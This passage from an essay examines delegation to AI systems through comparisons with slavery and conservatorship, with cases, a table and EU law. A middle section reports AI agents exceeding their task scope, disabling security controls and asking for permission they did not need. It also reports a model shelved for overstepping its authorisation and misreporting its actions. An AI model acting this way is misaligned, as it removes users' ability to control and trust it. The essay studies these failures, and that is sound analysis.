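The post also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. The colonoscopy results partly support this, since the Norwegian doctors worked as well as before once the software was gone. But people can respond late only if some of them still know how to do the work, and the insurer that kept no claims handlers would find out too late that it needed them.

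Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. In their account every change reinforces the last, but historically people have organised against new technologies, and trends have reversed. OpenAI's pauses after an alarming incident are a small example of such a reaction, though they were brief. Jedlička also counts lock-in among the forces at work, so he expects a less predictable future, not a safe one.

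Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post in which Kulveit (2025) shared the paper, asks whether a gradual, peaceful loss of power would be bad at all. The British aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, draws the opposite lesson from the same history in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others.

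Duvenaud and Barnett are answering different questions. Duvenaud argues that owning nearly everything did not keep the aristocrats in control, and Barnett argues that losing control did them no great wrong. Barnett may be right about the aristocrats, who could still go to court, keep their property and leave the country. But the courts and parliaments that protected them depended on human taxpayers, soldiers and workers, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would go on protecting people they no longer needed.

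## Sorting delegation to AI by scope, withdrawal and standing

The British aristocrats lost their influence without selling it, and most people who rely on AI have not sold anything either. A woman who lets an AI assistant manage her money and letters is in a very different position from someone who has sold himself. The assistant follows her orders, doesn't own her and has no claim to her labour. No court will make her keep using it, and she can still sue her bank, her employer and the company that supplies the assistant.

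There is usually no single moment of consent either. Mill's slave gives up his liberty in one act, but the woman may have begun by asking for help with a difficult letter, then let the assistant answer routine messages, and later linked her bank account because typing in the figures was tiresome. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave like people, says, "Each act of delegation is small; the aggregate is a transfer of agency."

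Because Feinberg's standard rises with the stakes, it is hard to apply to a series of small steps. None of her steps had high stakes, so nobody had a reason to ask whether she meant to hand over so much. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, recommends that any delegation of decisions to AI be explicit, intended and not secret. That would rule out software that takes over decisions without telling people, but it would not have helped her, because she knew about every step.

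The comparison with slavery does hold in two respects. She hands over decisions, and she may find it hard to take them back if she has lost skills or grown attached to the assistant. Mill's point about evidence then applies to her too, because if she could not easily stop, her carrying on is a poor sign that the arrangement suits her.

### Happy slaves and conservatorships

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the comparison much further. He defines a slave as a person who lives under someone else's control. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of human tasks, that is far cleverer than people and acts in their interests. People let it choose their dinner, jobs, partners and votes. It chooses better than they do, so anyone who insists on deciding for herself has a worse life. Krook calls the people who let it choose "happy slaves",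 recalling the American slave owners who claimed that their slaves were content. He holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy.

His definition leaves out whether the person can leave. It would count Stevens the butler as a slave, though he could give notice whenever he liked. Krook's evidence about happiness has the same gap. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass was describing people who could not leave and whose masters wanted them to seem cheerful. The contentment of someone who can ignore the machine at any time is better evidence, though not conclusive.

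Krook's main analogy is conservatorship, in which a judge puts a guardian in charge of a person's affairs. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears's father controlled her money, her work, her daily schedule and whether she could marry. Spears could not leave, as she told the judge when she asked for her life back. But a judge imposed the arrangement on her, whereas the people in Krook's story drift into theirs and can at first leave.

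To close this gap, Krook assumes that institutions will come to resist human decisions. An insurer might refuse to cover a patient who rejects the treatment the AI recommends, or a bank might lend only to people whose budgets an AI manages. People would then lose the power to withdraw even though no court had ordered it. Krook's comparison depends on this assumption more than on any other. It could prove true, but he supports it mainly with the conservatorship analogy itself.

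Krook also suggests that because Spears took thirteen years to escape, humanity might take a long time to recover its skills. But lost skills didn't hold Spears back. Krook himself notes that she was still touring and choreographing dances after her father took control. She lacked the legal right to run her life, which a judge could restore by signing an order. Someone who has relied on AI for years still has that right but may lack the skills, which a court can't give back.

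### Four questions for a delegation to AI

We can also sort delegations to AI with the four questions that separated a job from slavery, if we ask them about what happens in practice as well as the terms of service.

**Which decisions does the person hand over?** The answer should cover everything the system could do with the access it has, not only what she has asked it to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scoped delegation, which limits things like resources, operations, time and purpose, from unscoped delegation, which gives an agent authority it can reuse for other tasks. An agent is an AI system that acts, for example by sending messages or running programs, as well as answering questions. The answer should also include decisions on which she always follows the system's advice, because she can hand over a decision even to a system that has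 no permissions.

The length of the subscription matters less than when she will next have to choose. If her permission lapses at the end of a task, she has to decide again, but a standing permission continues until she remembers to end it.

**Who can end it, and how easily?** Formally, she can nearly always end it herself, at no charge. To find out how hard that would be in practice, she could stop for a week and see what goes wrong. Ending it would also leave in place whatever she cannot undo, such as messages the system has already sent.

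To contest an AI system's errors, the person who delegated to it needs a record of what it did and someone with the power to correct the errors, such as a bank, the supplier or a court.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a rule that answers some of these questions together. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easily reversible, while in fields such as healthcare the permissions would vary with the risk. Software would keep checking permissions and revoke them automatically when necessary. The rule is sensible for one task at a time, but a hundred low-stakes permissions can still add up to most of someone's week, so we should also ask the questions about all her permissions together. She can safely hand over a good deal if she could bear the consequences of stopping and has somewhere to take a complaint. If she could not bear them, she should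 recover the ability to stop before she hands over anything more.

### Five cases

A navigation app chooses a driver's route, one journey at a time. She can ignore any turn it suggests, and if it fails she will probably arrive late. A courier whose employer docks his pay whenever he leaves the suggested route can't ignore the same app, and his complaint is against his employer.

In the second case, a developer asks a coding agent to write tests for a new feature. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses this example to show that even a simple task needs access to documents and the team's code repository. It recommends that agents act only under a user's delegation and with the least privilege the task justifies. Suppose the agent can work on a separate copy of the code for one afternoon, and a colleague has to approve the result. If the work is bad, the developer deletes the copy.

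An agent with full access to someone's bank accounts and messages resembles the holder of a general power of attorney. The account owner can dismiss it at any moment, but she can't get back money it has spent. Suppose she has £12,000 and checks her statement once a week. Without a limit, she could lose all of it before she noticed. If her bank caps the agent's payments at £100 a day, she could lose at most £700 in a week. Like the fixed terms Kant wanted for hired workers, the cap lets her know the worst outcome in advance.

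The harm from messages is harder to cap, since she might lose her job over a single one to her employer. She could have the agent draft messages and then send them herself. Redress would also be harder to get than with a human attorney, whom she could sue. Nobody can sue an AI system, so she would have to claim against the bank or the supplier, and both could reply that she had authorised the agent.

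The fourth case is a companion system that someone consults about every personal choice. Krook quotes a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who wrote of trivial and complex problems alike that "often we decide together". The person in this case may have handed over nearly everything if we count the advice she follows, even though she has given the system no access to anything. She has nothing to contest, because each choice was formally hers.

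*Situating Vulnerability* focuses on whether the decision is the user's own. An AI companion can steer her by presenting one option as the caring one, or by gently repeating it until it feels like her idea. The paper goes too far in concluding that a user's satisfaction is no evidence of autonomy, because that would also discount the contentment of anyone who takes advice from a friend. Her satisfaction is stronger evidence if she has gone without the companion for a month and then chosen to return. Either way, her friends may try to persuade her to give it up, but on Mill's principles nobody may take it away.

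The last case is a benefits office that has used AI to assess claims for so long that none of its staff can assess one. It has handed over a single function and can cancel the contract at a few months' notice, but it could not do the work itself again until it had trained new assessors. The claimants, who never chose the system, are worse off than the office. If one of them appeals and the official who hears the appeal can only run the software again, nobody has reconsidered the claim.

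| Case | Permanence test | Breadth test | Standing test | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation app | Passes | Passes | Passes | None needed |
| Coding agent with limited permissions | Passes | Passes | Passes, given a record of its work | Keep the limits and the approval |
| Agent with full access to money and messages | Passes, except for acts she cannot undo | Fails | Doubtful, as nobody may accept liability | Cap payments and approve messages |
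| Companion consulted on everything | Passes formally, doubtful in practice | Passes on permissions, fails on advice | Passes | Suggest a trial break |
| Office whose staff cannot do the work | Passes formally, fails in practice | Passes | Fails for the claimants | Keep some staff who can assess claims |

All five cases would pass a purely formal permanence test. The agent with full access would fail a breadth test even though its user can dismiss it, while the office would pass even though it cannot manage without its software. Only the standing test draws attention to the claimants.

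One case can also turn into another. Someone who gives an agent full access today and doesn't look at a bill for five years may, like the benefits office, become unable to take back what she delegated, which in her case is the running of her own affairs. Her delegation would then be both broad and permanent, as slavery is, though she would still have no master. The questions are therefore worth asking again every year or so.

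### When agents exceed their permissions

The cases so far assume that an AI system does only what its user allows, but agents sometimes do more. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegation to agents, counts 498 cases in which an agent acted outside the intended scope of its task. In 276 of them it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 88 it bypassed or disabled security controls, and in 52 it went beyond its role, for example by changing a document when the user wanted only advice. The study also counts 81 cases in which the agent asked for permission it did not need. Because the study collected failures, these numbers do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

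In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also used external tools when this was unsafe, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the earlier GPT-6 Astra more likely than older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

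Users want persistent agents, which is part of the difficulty. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Jain finds it hard to balance this against keeping an agent within its limits. An agent that works around a broken link is useful, but the same habit may lead it to work around a refusal.

This affects how people should answer the first question. If a user tells her agent not to spend more than £50, the limit depends on the agent following the instruction. If she gives it a card with £50 on it, the bank enforces the limit whatever the agent does. Barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's network filter did in September, but an agent that ignores its instructions still has to find a gap in the barrier.

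Inaccurate reporting by an AI agent undermines its user's power to withdraw, since she won't dismiss the agent if she doesn't know what it has done. She should therefore rely on records such as her bank statement or the messages in her outbox, rather than on the agent's own summary.

### Depending on the supplier

If anyone has power, in Pettit's sense, over the woman with the assistant, it is the company that supplies the assistant. The company can raise the price, close her account, or replace the system overnight with one that gives different advice. It may never do any of these things to her disadvantage, but she could not stop it. The assistant might mislead her too, but the company has more power because it can correct or withdraw the assistant.

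GPT-6.1 Astra shows how this can matter. Rai reports that OpenAI was due to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. If OpenAI had released it, a less obedient model might have used permissions that some people gave to an earlier one. OpenAI protected its users by holding Astra back, but they had no say, and a company under more financial pressure might have decided otherwise.

A supplier's power is still much smaller than a master's. A water company's customers depend on it, but nobody thinks they are slaves. However, the company cannot influence whom they marry or how they vote, while the supplier of an AI companion that someone consults about everything might be able to. The supplier's power grows with the range of matters the user hands over, even if the user has not formally authorised the system to do anything.

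An equally good alternative would help her, as it would help Pettit's outspoken employee. Leaving would also be easier if she could take her records. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain, in a machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided. But this may not include what the assistant has inferred about her habits, which may be what she would miss most.

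Other companies, such as shops and banks, can also limit her choices by blocking the agent she prefers. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that the law should protect agents from such arbitrary exclusion if they are authorised, bounded, revocable and accountable. An agent whose authority the user can't revoke would have no claim to protection. The right to enter the platform would belong to the user rather than the agent's supplier, so she could keep it if she changed suppliers. The proposal would make broad delegation easier while preserving the features that make it tolerable.

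### What European law guarantees

European law already protects withdrawal and standing to some extent, mainly through the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 7(3) (reproduced in Algolia's *CHAPTER II Principles*) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, just as revoking a power of attorney does not undo a sale the attorney has already made. The right to withdraw covers only data used on the basis of consent, and companies often have other grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract.

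Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is a bank that rejects a loan application by software alone. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. But people who have consented can still ask for a human to intervene, put their point of view and contest the decision, under the wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. So an adult who agrees to let a machine decide keeps the right to object to the result, unlike someone who has sold himself into slavery.

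These articles have limited use in the five cases. Article 22 concerns decisions that others make about a person, so it does not help someone whose own assistant chooses badly for her. It does help the benefits claimants, provided the official who intervenes can assess a claim. The wording could also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

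*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with human control. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. These include systems that decide who qualifies for essential public benefits, but ordinarily not navigation apps or coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and use a stop button or something similar to halt it "in a safe state".

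The article doesn't apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they form part of regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that bought its software in 2026 could therefore have until 2030.

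Article 14 gives the power to stop the system to the staff who use it rather than to the people it affects. A stop button would also achieve little at the benefits office if nobody can assess claims by hand. Halting the software would leave claimants unpaid, and it is hard to see what a safe state would be.

### The case for broad delegation

None of this shows that people should delegate as little as possible. Rich people have long handed over a great deal to secretaries, accountants and housekeepers, and few people think this makes them less free. It gives them time for what they care about, and they keep control because they can check one employee against another and replace any of them. If AI gives a nurse with two children the same help, she may well control more of her life than before.

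People also sometimes choose better with help. Krook reports insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He worries that a car designed to prevent all harm might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. That is a reason to object to a car that overrules its passengers, and to a law that leaves them no other way to travel, but not a reason to prefer driving badly oneself. Someone who wants to stop gambling might ask an agent to block her transfers to betting sites, as Odysseus asked his sailors to ignore his orders.

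A broader defence holds that people have always given up some abilities for a safer and more predictable life. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) considers this defence, along with the example of single cells that joined to form larger organisms. It accepts that such bargains can be reasonable, but asks who would decide that AI may take over nearly all human agency, and whether handing it over would ever be completely safe. The second question sets too high a standard, since even delegation to a doctor is not completely safe. The first is harder to answer, because each person can decide for herself but not for everyone else. The example of the cells gives the defence little support, since a liver cell cannot leave the body and live.

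Disabled people have perhaps the best case for delegating widely. Campaigners for independent living have argued since the 1970s that independence means controlling the help one receives, not doing without it. A man with paralysis might use an AI agent to write his messages, pay his bills and run his heating, when otherwise a carer would read his letters and know what he spends. The agent's full access to his accounts, which looked like the most worrying feature of the third case, gives him more privacy and control than he had with a carer.

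His situation also shows that the third question needs adjusting. Asking whether he could manage for a week without the agent is unfair, because he would need some kind of help whatever he had chosen. The question for him should be whether he can change his helper. He is less at risk from losing skills than from a supplier closing his account on a Friday evening, and he would be safer with a second service that already has his settings and a person he can ring if both fail.
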